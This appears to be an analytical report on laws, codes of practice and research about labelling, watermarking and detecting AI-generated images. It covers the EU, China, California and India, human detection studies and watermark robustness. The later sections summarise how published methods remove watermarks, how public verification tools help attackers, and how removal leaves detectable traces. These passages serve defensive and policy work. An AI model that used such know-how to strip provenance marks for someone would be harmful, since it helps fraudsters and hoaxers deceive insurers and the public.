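Providers also needn't mark minor edits, such as removing red-eye or adjusting colours slightly, but replacing a face goes well beyond that. Neither duty applies where the law authorises the use of AI to investigate crime, which could cover pictures of invented people used as fillers in a police line-up.

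Art and satire get a lighter disclosure duty instead of a full exemption. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly. A clearly humorous picture of a politician qualifies, but one that viewers might take for news doesn't. A work that both informs and entertains counts as informative, so a documentary that gives a witness an invented face would often need the ordinary label.

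The EU amended the act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July. The disclosure duty still began on 2 August 2026, as did the marking duty for new generators, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking duty. Both duties now apply in full, though nobody has to label deepfakes made before August.

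### How an invented person can be a deepfake

Under the act, a picture counts as a deepfake only if it resembles "existing" people, things or events. On an ordinary reading, this would exclude the picture of the laughing woman in the café, who resembles nobody in particular. The European Commission reads the word more broadly and treats a person in a picture as "existing" if they could plausibly exist. That reading still excludes a dragon or a man flying unaided.

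The picture must also be capable of misleading someone about its authenticity or truth. Photorealism makes this more likely, but it also depends on the context and the likely audience, including children and older people, who may be easier to fool. The deployer's intentions are irrelevant. *Always read the label*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, called the breadth of the deepfake concept the most surprising part of the guidelines for many businesses, because people usually take "deepfake" to imply impersonation or malice.

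In the Commission's examples, a real car against a generated background isn't a deepfake if the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car, but a realistic invented influencer trying out a sponsored product is one, and doesn't qualify for the lighter rules for creative work. The café customer is closer to the influencer because she appears to be enjoying the owner's coffee, so the owner should probably label her. An invented passer-by blurred in the background might not need a label.

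A court could reject this reading, because it goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of "existing" and the guidelines aren't binding. The Commission approved the text in July, but according to its cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now lists them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

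The broad reading does suit the purpose of the law. The man in the flooded living room is invented, but an insurer who believes the picture loses as much money as if it showed a real person.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but doesn't specify how. In June 2026, independent experts filled in the details in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). The code is voluntary, but the European Commission has accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign it have to convince national authorities that their own measures are good enough.

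Companies that sign must mark images with both an invisible watermark and digitally signed metadata. The metadata records that AI made or changed the picture and includes a time stamp where possible. The experts required both markings because they judged that no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements. A company may later switch to a single technique if it can prove that the technique works as well as the two together.

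Companies must test their marks before release and regularly afterwards. The tests cover ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as well as deliberate attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto another picture. But the Code sets no minimum score, and companies use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They may invite outside experts but don't have to. A regulator can ask for the test documents but will find it hard to compare companies that measured different things.

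Each company must also offer a free tool for reading its marks. The tool must show whether a result came from metadata or a watermark, and delete uploaded pictures straight after the check. Users can download a signed record of the result, which an insurer could keep in the claim file. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers get unlimited checks. Insurers aren't on that list, so a company could limit how many claims insurers screen.

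At present, a claims handler may have to try several companies' tools in turn. By 2 February 2027, companies that sign the Code must make their watermark tools work together. They can do this with a shared tool, a common way to query each other's tools, a public signpost in the image that identifies the right tool, or another solution that works comparably well.

The Code requires companies to forbid users from intentionally removing or altering metadata. They can put the ban in their usage policy, their terms or the system's documentation, with exceptions for purposes such as security audits and research. That clause doesn't mention watermarks, but companies separately promise not to offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to get around either metadata or watermarks. They must also try to preserve metadata on pictures that users upload, including metadata added by other companies if it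 follows an open standard.

The European Commission's list of signatories (2026) includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, but not Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI or SpaceXSI. OpenAI's and Google's general usage policies lack the required ban on removing metadata, so both companies would have to rely on other terms or on their documentation.

The Code's section on visible labels is for deployers. A label must show the letters "AI" clearly, and viewers must be able to notice it without clicking anything. The EU supplies free icons, including versions with the words "generated" and "modified", but deployers may design their own. For art and satire, deployers can put the disclosure in the opening credits, beside the picture or on an exhibition leaflet. The Code only encourages providers to build a labelling button into the generator.

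The experts specified that a label shows where a picture came from and isn't meant to indicate whether people should trust it.

### China, California and India

The EU makes the publisher responsible for the visible label, while China gives that duty first to the generator's provider. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in effect since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on AI-made pictures that could confuse the public, including generated faces. The label's lettering must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side. Providers must also put information about the picture's origin in the metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

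A user in China can still ask for a picture without the visible label. The provider may supply one after making clear in the user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. This is a sensible compromise for a designer who wants to place the label neatly in a finished poster. But the record also identifies people who asked for unlabelled pictures, which exposes satirists in the same way as a provider's account records do.

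Chinese platforms also check posts for signs of AI. If a platform finds the metadata, it labels the post as AI-generated. If it finds no metadata, it labels the post as possibly AI-generated when the user declares the use of AI, and as suspected of being AI-generated when it detects other traces of AI. These grades are more accurate than a single verdict because they show viewers how strong the evidence is.

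California's AI Transparency Act is less strict. It covers generators with more than a million monthly users, which must put an invisible disclosure in their images where feasible and provide a free tool for detecting it. They must also offer users an optional visible label. FIRE objects to forced labels as compelled speech. The act doesn't force anyone to publish one, but viewers therefore see a visible label only if the user chooses to include it. The legislature passed the act in 2024 and in 2025 delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026. From 2027, large platforms must show users whether a post carries provenance data, and must not knowingly strip it.

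India's rules are the strictest of the four on visible labels. The government's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover realistic pictures that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event, so the café customer would probably count. A service that generates such pictures must label them prominently, embed permanent metadata where feasible, and prevent users from removing either. The final rules dropped a draft requirement that the label fill at least 10% of the picture. Services must also try to block some pictures, including ones that falsely depict a person or event in a way likely to deceive.

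| | Who adds a visible label | Invisible mark from the generator | Picture without a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Professional users who make deepfakes | Required; metadata and a watermark under the Code | Available, but a professional user must then disclose a deepfake |
| China | The generator, and users who post online | Metadata required, watermark encouraged | Available if the user accepts the duty to label |
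| California | Nobody has to, but large generators must offer it | Required where feasible | Available |
| India | The generator | Permanent metadata or similar, where feasible | Not available for realistic people and events |

### Requests A to E under the four sets of rules

This table assumes that a large hosted generator makes the picture and that the user is in the place named. Each generator must also add its invisible marks to the pictures made for requests A to D.

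| Request | EU | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: café customer | Owner should probably label it | Labelled, unless the owner takes on that duty | Label optional | Labelled |
| B: same, past a detector | As A | As A | As A | As A |
| C: flood claim | Label duty probably doesn't reach a private claimant | Labelled, unless the claimant asks for a clean copy | Label optional | Service must try to block it if deceptive |
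| D: real person | Professional users must label it, more lightly for evident satire | Labelled, and the user must declare it when posting | Label optional | Service must try to block a deceptive picture and label others |
| E: mark removal | Companies that signed the Code can't offer a tool for it | Malicious removal banned, along with tools for it | Users face no specific ban | Service can't allow it |

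Request B gets the same treatment as A because these duties concern labels and marks, which detectors don't check for. The café owner can ask for a picture that passes a detector, as long as it keeps the marks and carries any required label. An advertising site that bans AI images would still see that label. A European laboratory that uses pictures only for research doesn't have to label them, because the European Commission treats AI output used in scientific research as outside the act.

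The European rules help the insurer least with Request C. Someone who makes one false claim about their own living room is probably acting in a personal capacity, so Article 50 doesn't require them to label the picture. They would still be committing fraud, and the provider would still have to mark the picture. In China, the claimant could ask for a copy without a visible label and send it privately, but would leave a record. The Indian rules come closest to stopping the picture, although an Indian service can't recognise a false claim either if the user doesn't mention it.

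### Who is liable when a mark disappears

If a user strips the marks from an AI picture and somebody is deceived, liability in the EU depends mainly on who the user is, because Article 50 does not directly forbid anyone to remove a mark.

The café owner must disclose a deepfake whether or not the image carries the provider's watermark, so an owner who strips the watermark and prints no label has broken the same rule as one who only forgot the label. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. A café with a turnover of €400,000 would face at most €12,000, and probably far less for a first mistake.

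A private person who removes a mark may be breaking the provider's terms and could lose their account. Any further liability would come from other laws, such as those on fraud, defamation or privacy.

The provider isn't automatically liable for what the user did. It has to use marks that are as robust as current technology reasonably allows, and the Code accepts that companies can't guarantee how users will behave. A regulator would therefore probably ask how the mark was lost. The provider would have a good defence if a skilled attacker had defeated a well-tested watermark, but a much weaker one if an ordinary screenshot had destroyed every mark.

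People who only pass the picture on have no labelling duty under Article 50, because they didn't use AI to make it. That includes platforms that host the picture, although the largest platforms have separate duties to reduce risks from deceptive media. It can also include a company that ordered an advertisement from an agency without deciding how the agency used AI. If the agency labels the picture and the company crops the label out, Article 50 may not make either of them responsible for the missing label. The agency could guard against this with a contract that requires the company to keep the label, and the Commission recommends contract terms of this kind.

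Chinese law bars anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or providing tools for doing so. California penalises companies rather than ordinary users. A company whose generator breaks the state's act can owe $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If the company licenses its model to another firm and learns that the firm has disabled the invisible disclosure, it must withdraw the licence within 96 hours. In India, a service that knowingly allows unlabelled pictures risks losing its legal protection against liability for what users post.

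The Chinese approach has the clearest advantage for the insurer because it treats removing the mark as wrong even before anyone files a claim. But proving who removed a mark is hard under any of these laws, especially if nobody can tell that the picture ever had one.

### Labels on honest work

A visible "AI" label can ruin a film still, and on the invented faces in a police line-up it would reveal the suspect. Labelling laws allow for many such cases by permitting a later or less prominent label, or none. In the EU, a storyboard that never leaves the production team needs no public label, a feature film can disclose its deepfakes in the credits, and an invented face in a line-up may be exempt.

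The café owner complains instead that customers may think less of a café that advertises with AI. Supporters reply that if learning the laughing woman doesn't exist would change customers' minds, the owner is asking to withhold information that matters to them. This is convincing when the picture suggests something about the café, such as that people enjoy themselves there. It is weaker when customers simply dislike AI, because they would probably accept a photograph of a paid model who had never tasted the coffee, even though it would carry no label saying so.

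A standard label is an awkward fit for documentaries. The Letby film put the words "Digitally Anonymised" beside its altered faces, which explains more than "AI" does, yet a film-maker who had signed the Code would have to show "AI" as well. A standard sign helps viewers because they can recognise it anywhere, but the film-makers' own wording is better here.

### Deceivers who will not label

The most common objection to visible labels is that honest people will label their pictures and deceivers won't. This is largely true when the publisher has to add the label, but less so when the generator adds it by default, because some deceivers are careless and leave it on. Several of the fake pictures of captured American soldiers still had Gemini's logo in the corner.

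A labelling duty can also make deceivers easier to punish. To prove fraud, a prosecutor usually has to show that the person meant to deceive. Under Article 50, a regulator needs to show only that a professional user made a deepfake and didn't disclose it. A company that fills its website with invented customers would therefore struggle to defend itself by saying it meant no harm. Article 50 doesn't cover private hoaxers, so it wouldn't make them easier to punish.

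Open-weight models are harder to deal with. In comments on a draft of the Code, WITNESS (2026) proposed spreading the duty of marking along the supply chain. Developers would build marking into the model during training, people who adapt the model would preserve it where feasible, and sites that host models would make sure the models kept suitable marking or had it added. The final Code only encourages developers to build marking into their models. California goes further for hosting sites, which from 2027 must not knowingly offer a generator that leaves out the required disclosures. Neither approach affects models that people have already downloaded.

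Labels could even help the deceivers who avoid them. If nearly every AI picture made in good faith carries a label, people may start to assume that a picture without one came from a camera.

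## Whether viewers can tell, and whether labels help them

Viewers need labels less if they can recognise AI pictures on their own. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) ran the test that comes closest to the flood claim. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people send to insurers and shops, such as dented cars, spoiled food, weather damage and receipts. A language model described each photograph, including flaws such as poor light or clutter, and six image generators each made a picture from the description. The researchers used every picture instead of choosing the best. They then asked 136 adults without forensic training to judge 20 images each, half of them real, so guessing would give a score of 50%.

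Participants answered "unsure" about 5% of the time and were right in 64.8% of the remaining cases. They mistook 34.6% of the AI pictures for real photographs and 35.8% of the real photographs for fakes. They recognised 93.0% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 52.5% from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, 51.0% from Black Forest Labs' Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

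Participants did slightly better than chance in the last two results, although Tan and colleagues call these results indistinguishable from chance. Participants called only 35.8% of the real photographs fake, so they suspected the AI pictures more often. With equal numbers of Google's pictures and real photographs, they would have been right about 56% of the time.

This would be little help to an insurer. In the earlier example of 900 photographs and 100 AI-made images, a claims handler with these error rates would catch about 49 fakes and wrongly suspect about 322 honest customers. A picture the handler suspected would have only a 13% chance of being AI-made, compared with 10% for any picture in the group.

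The handler could do somewhat better by acting only on strong suspicions, since participants were right 82% of the time when they felt completely certain. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longest on the pictures they found hardest. Four general-purpose AI models correctly identified every real photograph but missed more than half of the fakes, and the best of three specialised detectors caught only 9% of the fakes.

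The pictures showed objects, not people, and 98% of the participants' written explanations were in Chinese, so the figures may not hold for other pictures or other groups.

### Faces and everyday scenes

Studies of other kinds of picture have produced scores from below chance to 85%. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from one week in August 2024 to a Microsoft online quiz that mixed people, landscapes and other subjects. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) used only pictures of people, from portraits to candid groups. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) compared everyday scenes with scenes of war, disaster and the like. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used a smaller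 web quiz with deliberately difficult images.

Two studies of faces used the same public collection of photographs. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used ChatGPT to create a new person for each photograph, with similar lighting, background and general type of face. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 to recreate the portraits as closely as possible.

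Guessing would give 50% in every column of the table. A dash means that the table has no figure to give.

| Study | Participants | Pictures | Correct overall | AI pictures recognised | Photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 136 | Objects as evidence, six generators | 65% | 65% | 64% |
| Roca and colleagues | About 12,500 | Mixed subjects, generators from 2024 or earlier | 62% | 63% | About 60% |
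| Kamali and colleagues, main phase | 37,568 | People, by Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion | About 75% | 76% | 74% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, everyday | – | Everyday scenes | 69% | 58% | 80% |
| The same study, special scenes | – | War, disaster and similar | 60% | 40% | 79% |
| Pavão | 165 | Difficult images, by Midjourney | 54% | – | – |
| Kramer and colleagues, first experiment | 110 | Invented faces, by ChatGPT | 43% | About 20% | About 62% |
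| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | Portraits, by ChatGPT and Imagen 3 | 85% | 85% | 86% |

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. About two-thirds of the pictures in the Microsoft quiz were AI-made, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have beaten the 62% average.

The largest contrast is between the two studies of faces, perhaps partly because they used different ChatGPT image models. Kramer and colleagues also adjusted the overall look of each fake to resemble its matching photograph, which may have removed a useful clue, since many people in Kim and Kim's study reported looking for a painting-like appearance. Kim and Kim recruited volunteers for an online game and gave them four practice pictures with the right answers.

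Even a little practice can help. In *Bridging the Gap*, participants recognised 42% of AI images at first and 56% after seeing some examples. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested faces from an older type of generator. Without training, ordinary viewers recognised only about 31% of the fakes, and super-recognisers, who have exceptional memories for faces, recognised 41%. About five minutes of training helped both groups by a similar amount and brought the super-recognisers above chance. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training helped professionals too.

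In the best-known study in this field, published in 2022, Nightingale and Farid used faces from the same older type of generator. They reported that people could not tell the synthetic faces from real ones and trusted the synthetic ones more. That finding does not apply directly to full scenes from current generators.

Accuracy also varies widely between viewers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, returned to the 85% result and found that accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties. People using phones did 3.65 percentage points worse than people using computers. They note that a recent meta-analysis put human detection of deepfakes near chance, and suggest that their own task was easier because it used a narrow set of clean portraits.

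Knowing what the senator in request D looks like may not help viewers tell a generated picture of him from a photograph. Kramer and colleagues later tested pictures of celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, and concluded that these too were indistinguishable from photographs.

### Whether asking for "undetectable" fools more people

If viewers already accept about half of a generator's ordinary pictures as real, asking for an "undetectable" one can raise that share only to a limited extent. In the legal-evidence study, people accepted 51.5% of the pictures from Google's generator and 64.2% of the real photographs, so pictures as convincing as the photographs would have gained about 13 percentage points. The gain could be larger, because people sometimes find fakes more convincing than photographs. In the ChatGPT face study, participants accepted about 80% of the fakes and only 62% of the photographs.

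The legal-evidence pictures can't show how much a prompt's wording matters, since all the prompts asked for everyday flaws. *Human vs. AI* (Moeßner and Adel, 2024) compared prompts by level of detail. The short prompts were "photo of" and a single subject, such as a sandwich, and the long ones were sentences of about ten words. The 200 participants recognised 74% of the pictures from short prompts as AI-generated, and 85% of those from long ones. The researchers had expected this, because each extra detail gives a generator another chance to make a visible mistake. A user who adds many details might therefore get a less convincing picture, though none of these prompts asked for a casual style.

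Roca and colleagues concluded that the pictures that fool people most look realistic but not professional, and they suspect that people have learned to associate AI with a studio finish. Their quiz included older synthetic faces that resembled amateur photographs, and people recognised fewer than half of these as synthetic. But it included no pictures made from prompts asking for an amateur style.

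Choosing among results may matter more than any single word in the prompt. Kamali and colleagues selected 450 convincing pictures from more than 3,000. They later reused the prompts behind 39 of these, generating at least 11 new pictures from each without selecting any. The chosen pictures were harder to recognise as generated than 84% of the new ones. A hoaxer or an advertiser can make the same kind of choice without telling the provider.

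No experiment appears to have tested whether people are fooled more often by generated pictures when the prompt asks for a casual, flawed, phone-like style than when it doesn't specify a style. A good one could start with 100 ordinary scenes, such as a woman laughing in a café. One generator would make three versions of each scene, one from a plain description, one from the same description with a request for a phone snapshot, and one from the same description with the word "undetectable" added. The researchers would keep the first result each time, so that their choices didn't affect the comparison. They would also include real phone snapshots and real professional photographs, because a casual style might make people trust any picture more.

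Each participant would see one version of each scene and judge whether it was real. Suppose people judged 50% of the plain pictures and 55% of the phone-like ones to be real. The researchers would need about 1,600 judgements of each type of picture to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. In practice they would need more, because judgements by the same person, or of the same picture, tend to be alike. A separate group could see the pictures in a mock social media feed without any mention of AI, and answer questions only afterwards.

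The result could weaken the case for treating requests A and B differently. The café owner in request A innocently asked for a picture "like a real phone photo", and that wording might produce pictures that fool viewers more than "undetectable" does. If so, a rule against phrases that make pictures more deceptive would apply to request A before request B.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

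*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union. Each person judged the claims in 24 imitation social media posts. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels. Another saw the words "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image. A third group saw that label on only two thirds of the AI images and, wrongly, on one in three of the human-made ones.

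The labels helped a little with the posts that most worry supporters of labelling, which pair an AI image with a false claim. People correctly rejected the claim 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. At those rates, a label on a post seen by 100,000 people would stop about 2,800 of them from believing the claim, and about 15,100 would still believe it. The participants knew their task was to find false claims, so they may have been more sceptical than usual even without a label.

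Labels also made people less willing to believe true claims that came with AI images. People in the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, which were usually unlabeled. Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a scale where zero means no ability to tell them apart, the average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them.

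This is most likely because people used the label to judge whether the claim was true. That is a mistake, since a true story can be illustrated with an AI image, and the caption on a real photograph can be false.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of social media feeds, describes earlier research in which labels that only said an image was AI-generated reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on people's intention to engage with them. Labels that warned of harm did more to discourage people from sharing misinformation. Kamali and colleagues describe similar results for the words "potentially misleading". A platform or fact-checker that has seen the caption is better placed than the generator to add such a warning.

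It is less clear how many people would notice a label in ordinary use. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told the groups with labels about the labelling system in advance and didn't measure whether participants saw each label. Participants' impressions were unreliable, since 67.3% of the group where every label was correct said they had noticed AI images without labels, although there were none. The earlier assumption that half of viewers would notice a visible label therefore remains a guess.

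Honest users have some reason to fear labels. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not the disclosure was required. This supports the café owner's worry that customers will think less of the café.

Explaining why an AI image was used can reduce the effect. *Unspectacular Feed* describes another experiment, by Li and Lu, in which people responded better to AI news images when the publisher explained that they protected someone's privacy than when it mentioned saving money or gave a plain disclaimer. People still trusted the publisher less than if it had used photographs.

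Despite these problems, 75.7% of the participants who saw labels in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% didn't. People may value knowing where an image came from even when it doesn't improve their judgement of the news. This preference supports the argument that viewers have a right to know, but the evidence that labels reduce deception is weaker.

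### What happens to pictures without labels

When some items carry a warning, people may assume that those without one are accurate. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence for it from research on warnings attached to disputed content. The effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

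People believed more false claims with human-made images, which suggests that AI labels can have a similar effect. The evidence on unlabelled AI fakes is less direct. In the experiment with imitation posts, people who saw the faulty labelling system rejected fewer false claims with AI images than people who saw the correct one. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that labels elsewhere make people more likely to fall for an unlabelled fake. But the missing labels took away a useful warning and may also have made the images look more authentic, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. A cleaner comparison is between an unlabelled fake among labelled pictures and the same fake where no labels exist.

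Even a small effect of this kind could cancel the benefit of labels. Suppose a label lowers belief in a false post by 2.8 percentage points, as in the experiment, and the labelling system raises belief in each unlabelled fake by *x* points. If a share *s* of fakes keep their labels, overall belief in fakes falls only when 2.8*s* is greater than *x*(1 − *s*).

| Assumed rise in belief in unlabelled fakes (*x*) | Share of fakes that must keep a label |
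|---|---|
| 0.1 points | More than 3% |
| 1 point | More than 26% |
| 2.8 points | More than 50% |

This weakens the earlier argument that labels would inform more people than verification tools even if deceivers removed 97% of the labels. With only 3% of labels left, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in belief in the unlabelled fakes would outweigh the benefit. But nobody has measured this rise for photorealistic pictures in a real feed, and it probably grows as people get used to seeing labels.

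Platforms could reduce the effect by telling viewers that an image without a label isn't necessarily real. But the effect persisted in the research on warnings, so an explanation alone may not be enough.

### Real photographs dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes also make it easier for someone whom a real photograph embarrasses or incriminates to call it AI-made and have some people believe them. This advantage is known as the liar's dividend. Kamali and colleagues mention a politician who wrongly claimed in public that an authentic photograph of an opponent was AI-generated. Social media users showed the doubt that such a claim can exploit when they called the real photograph of Senator McConnell in rehabilitation fake, though that photograph came from his own office.

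In the quizzes, people readily dismissed real photographs as fake. Of the more than 1,000 images in the Microsoft quiz, only three had a success rate below 20%, and all three were real. The lowest rate, 12.6%, was for a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan. Its unusual colours and apparently frozen helicopter blades may have made people suspicious.

In the legal-evidence study, participants rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, often citing creases, warping or uneven text, which are normal on real receipts. This matters to an honest customer whose only proof of purchase is a crumpled receipt. Advice to look for odd lettering wouldn't have helped, because participants were already looking for it. Tan and colleagues suggest training people to tell ordinary flaws in a photograph from signs of AI.

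These results show that people could be open to believing a false denial, but they don't measure how well one works. To measure that, researchers would have to show people the same damaging photograph with and without a denial, then compare how many believed the photograph and how they judged the person in it. They would also need to vary who issues the denial, since a politician's supporters may accept one that other people would dismiss.

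A reliable record from a camera would make it harder for someone to claim that a real photograph is fake, but a false AI label would give them apparent proof. In discussions that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their experiment, one group worried that wrong labels on historical photographs could make people doubt events such as the Holocaust. Full Fact reports that Google's tool has already put false AI labels on politicians' images. A labelling system therefore needs a low rate of false positives, even if that means missing more fakes.

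### Feeds, courtrooms and private messages

People who take quizzes are told that some of the pictures are fake, and usually about half of them are. Participants in the study by Kamali and colleagues began by calling 63% of images fake, although they became less suspicious after a few pictures. Few people are so wary when they look through friends' holiday photographs, and being able to spot a fake doesn't help someone who never asks whether a picture is real.

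People scrolling through a feed also look quickly. When Kamali and colleagues randomly varied the viewing time, participants recognised 72% of AI images after one second and 82% after 20 seconds. Slow answers were worse in the legal-evidence study, but those participants chose how long to look and spent more time on difficult pictures, so the two results are compatible. A few extra seconds probably help with a given picture. However, a feed also offers clues that a quiz removes, such as the account's history and comments from people who have spotted a mistake.

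A court can also hear witnesses, compare a photograph with other exhibits, and ask who took it and who has held the file since. Tan and colleagues gave participants none of this information and recruited no judges or forensic examiners, so the 64.8% score doesn't predict how often a court would be wrong. But a court might consider the possibility of a fake only if one side raises it. The study is more like an online claims system, where an employee sees a small picture and a short explanation. The researchers stopped participants from zooming in to imitate such systems.

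Private messages may be the hardest setting to study. The recipient may know the apparent sender and have no reason to suspect the picture, and there are no strangers to point out a mistake. The sender can also choose a picture to fit what the recipient already fears or believes, and a quiz with a fixed set of images can't reproduce that.

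## Whether marks and detectors hold when a user works against them

Since viewers often accept an AI image as a photograph, a provider that makes realistic pictures freely has to rely on its marks to identify them as AI-made. Suppose a café owner and an insurance fraudster each start with a marked file. The owner may lose the marks by accident, for example by taking a screenshot or sending the picture through an app that strips metadata, while the fraudster may try to remove them. Engineers can test a mark against likely accidents before release, but a person who removes marks on purpose can keep adapting to the engineers' defenses.

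### Training a watermark to last

Google's SynthID has an encoder, which marks a finished image, and a decoder, which later checks for the mark. To make the mark durable, Gowal and colleagues train the two together and alter the images between those steps with randomly chosen everyday changes, such as a crop, a colour filter or added text. Across many images and changes, training pushes the decoder's output towards +1 for altered images that were marked and −1 for altered images that were not. The visible difference between the original and the marked image must also stay below a set limit. The encoder and decoder therefore learn to use a signal that survives those changes.

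Watermark designers must trade off how invisible a mark is, how well it survives changes to the image, and how much information it carries. For example, if the signal is kept equally faint, a longer hidden message leaves less of it for each bit. People who rated watermarked images found that one watermark that survived many changes well also left the most visible flaws.

SynthID detects its watermark separately from reading the message it carries, so it can identify a marked image even when damage has corrupted the message. After the harshest combinations of changes in the developers' tests, the decoder found 98% of the marks but read only 89% of the message bits correctly. In a 136-bit message, that is about 15 wrong bits. A claims handler might learn that an image carries a SynthID watermark without learning which customer or generator it came from, unless the message includes enough redundancy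 to correct the errors.

The developers also want the encoder to add less than 10% to the time a generator takes. They expect decoders to run far more often than encoders, because platforms may eventually check most of the images people upload. Running a faster, less robust decoder first would save computing time but might miss some damaged marks.

### What ordinary handling does

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday changes. They compared it with seven other watermarking models, setting each decoder to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

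| Change to the image | Marks found, SynthID-O | Marks found, best rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Everyday changes of random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| The same changes at their strongest | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Combined changes at their strongest | 98.06% | 55.96% |

SynthID's developers chose the 30 changes and had designed it to survive changes of this kind, so the comparison may make it look better than it is. But a mark that survives all 30 will survive most of what a careless user does to a picture, as the mark in the fake picture of Senator McConnell did.

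A platform that checked a billion unmarked photographs with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag a million of them. To flag fewer, it would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more of the images that do carry a mark.

Metadata is much more fragile. A C2PA record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the exact bytes of the file. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that recompressing a picture or converting it to another format changes those bytes. The code then no longer matches, even if the picture looks identical. OpenAI lists uploads, resizing and screenshots among the ordinary events that can strip or break its metadata.

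The C2PA standard also allows a looser link between a picture and its record, using a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance. That link can survive compression, but an attacker may be able to make a different picture match the same record.

Meta's Pixel Seal watermark, like SynthID, survives such handling. Nemecek and colleagues added it to 500 AI images and made three altered copies of each, imitating compression, cropping and a screenshot. Their decoder found the mark in all 1,500 copies. Even in the worst-affected copy, about 90% of the hidden bits were correct, and the decoder needed only 75%.

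### Why keys and access matter

An attacker may want to remove a watermark, forge it, change its hidden message, or steal the models or secret keys behind it. How hard this is depends on what the attacker has. Someone who can only use the public service knows far less than someone with a copy of the encoder and decoder. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out on a large scale.

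Having the same picture with and without its mark helps an attacker a great deal. This gives providers another reason to refuse request E, in which the user wants a mark removed from a finished image. A provider that removed invisible marks on request would give every such user a matching pair, which could help someone attack the marks on other people's images.

A secret key protects a watermark when only the key holder can test for the mark, because a person who has tried to remove it can't tell whether they succeeded. With a public verification tool, anyone can find out by uploading the result.

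*Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google first offered SynthID's verification service to trusted testers and later opened it to everyone. Opening it was probably the right choice, because a mark that only insiders can read does little for an insurer or a newspaper. But the remaining protection now comes largely from limits on how many checks each person can run, which slow down someone who wants to test thousands of altered copies but also hinder an insurer with thousands of claims.

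Providers can update a decoder when they learn of a new attack, but not the marks in pictures already published. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID. A weakness in the encoder would affect every image it had marked, including those from other companies that use the same version.

### Deliberate removal and the traces it leaves

In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) studied six published removal methods. Three removed the mark from every image tested, although two of these often altered the picture more than the researchers allowed. The least effective method removed it from 1% of images. The researchers worked mostly with a research watermark that uses a secret key, so these figures don't show how SynthID would perform. Earlier theoretical work had shown that an attacker with enough resources can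 remove even a robust watermark while preserving the picture's quality.

A determined user may be able to remove a watermark, but doing so tends to leave statistical traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a separate detector for each removal method. With thresholds set to flag about 1% of clean images, every detector caught at least 99% of the processed images.

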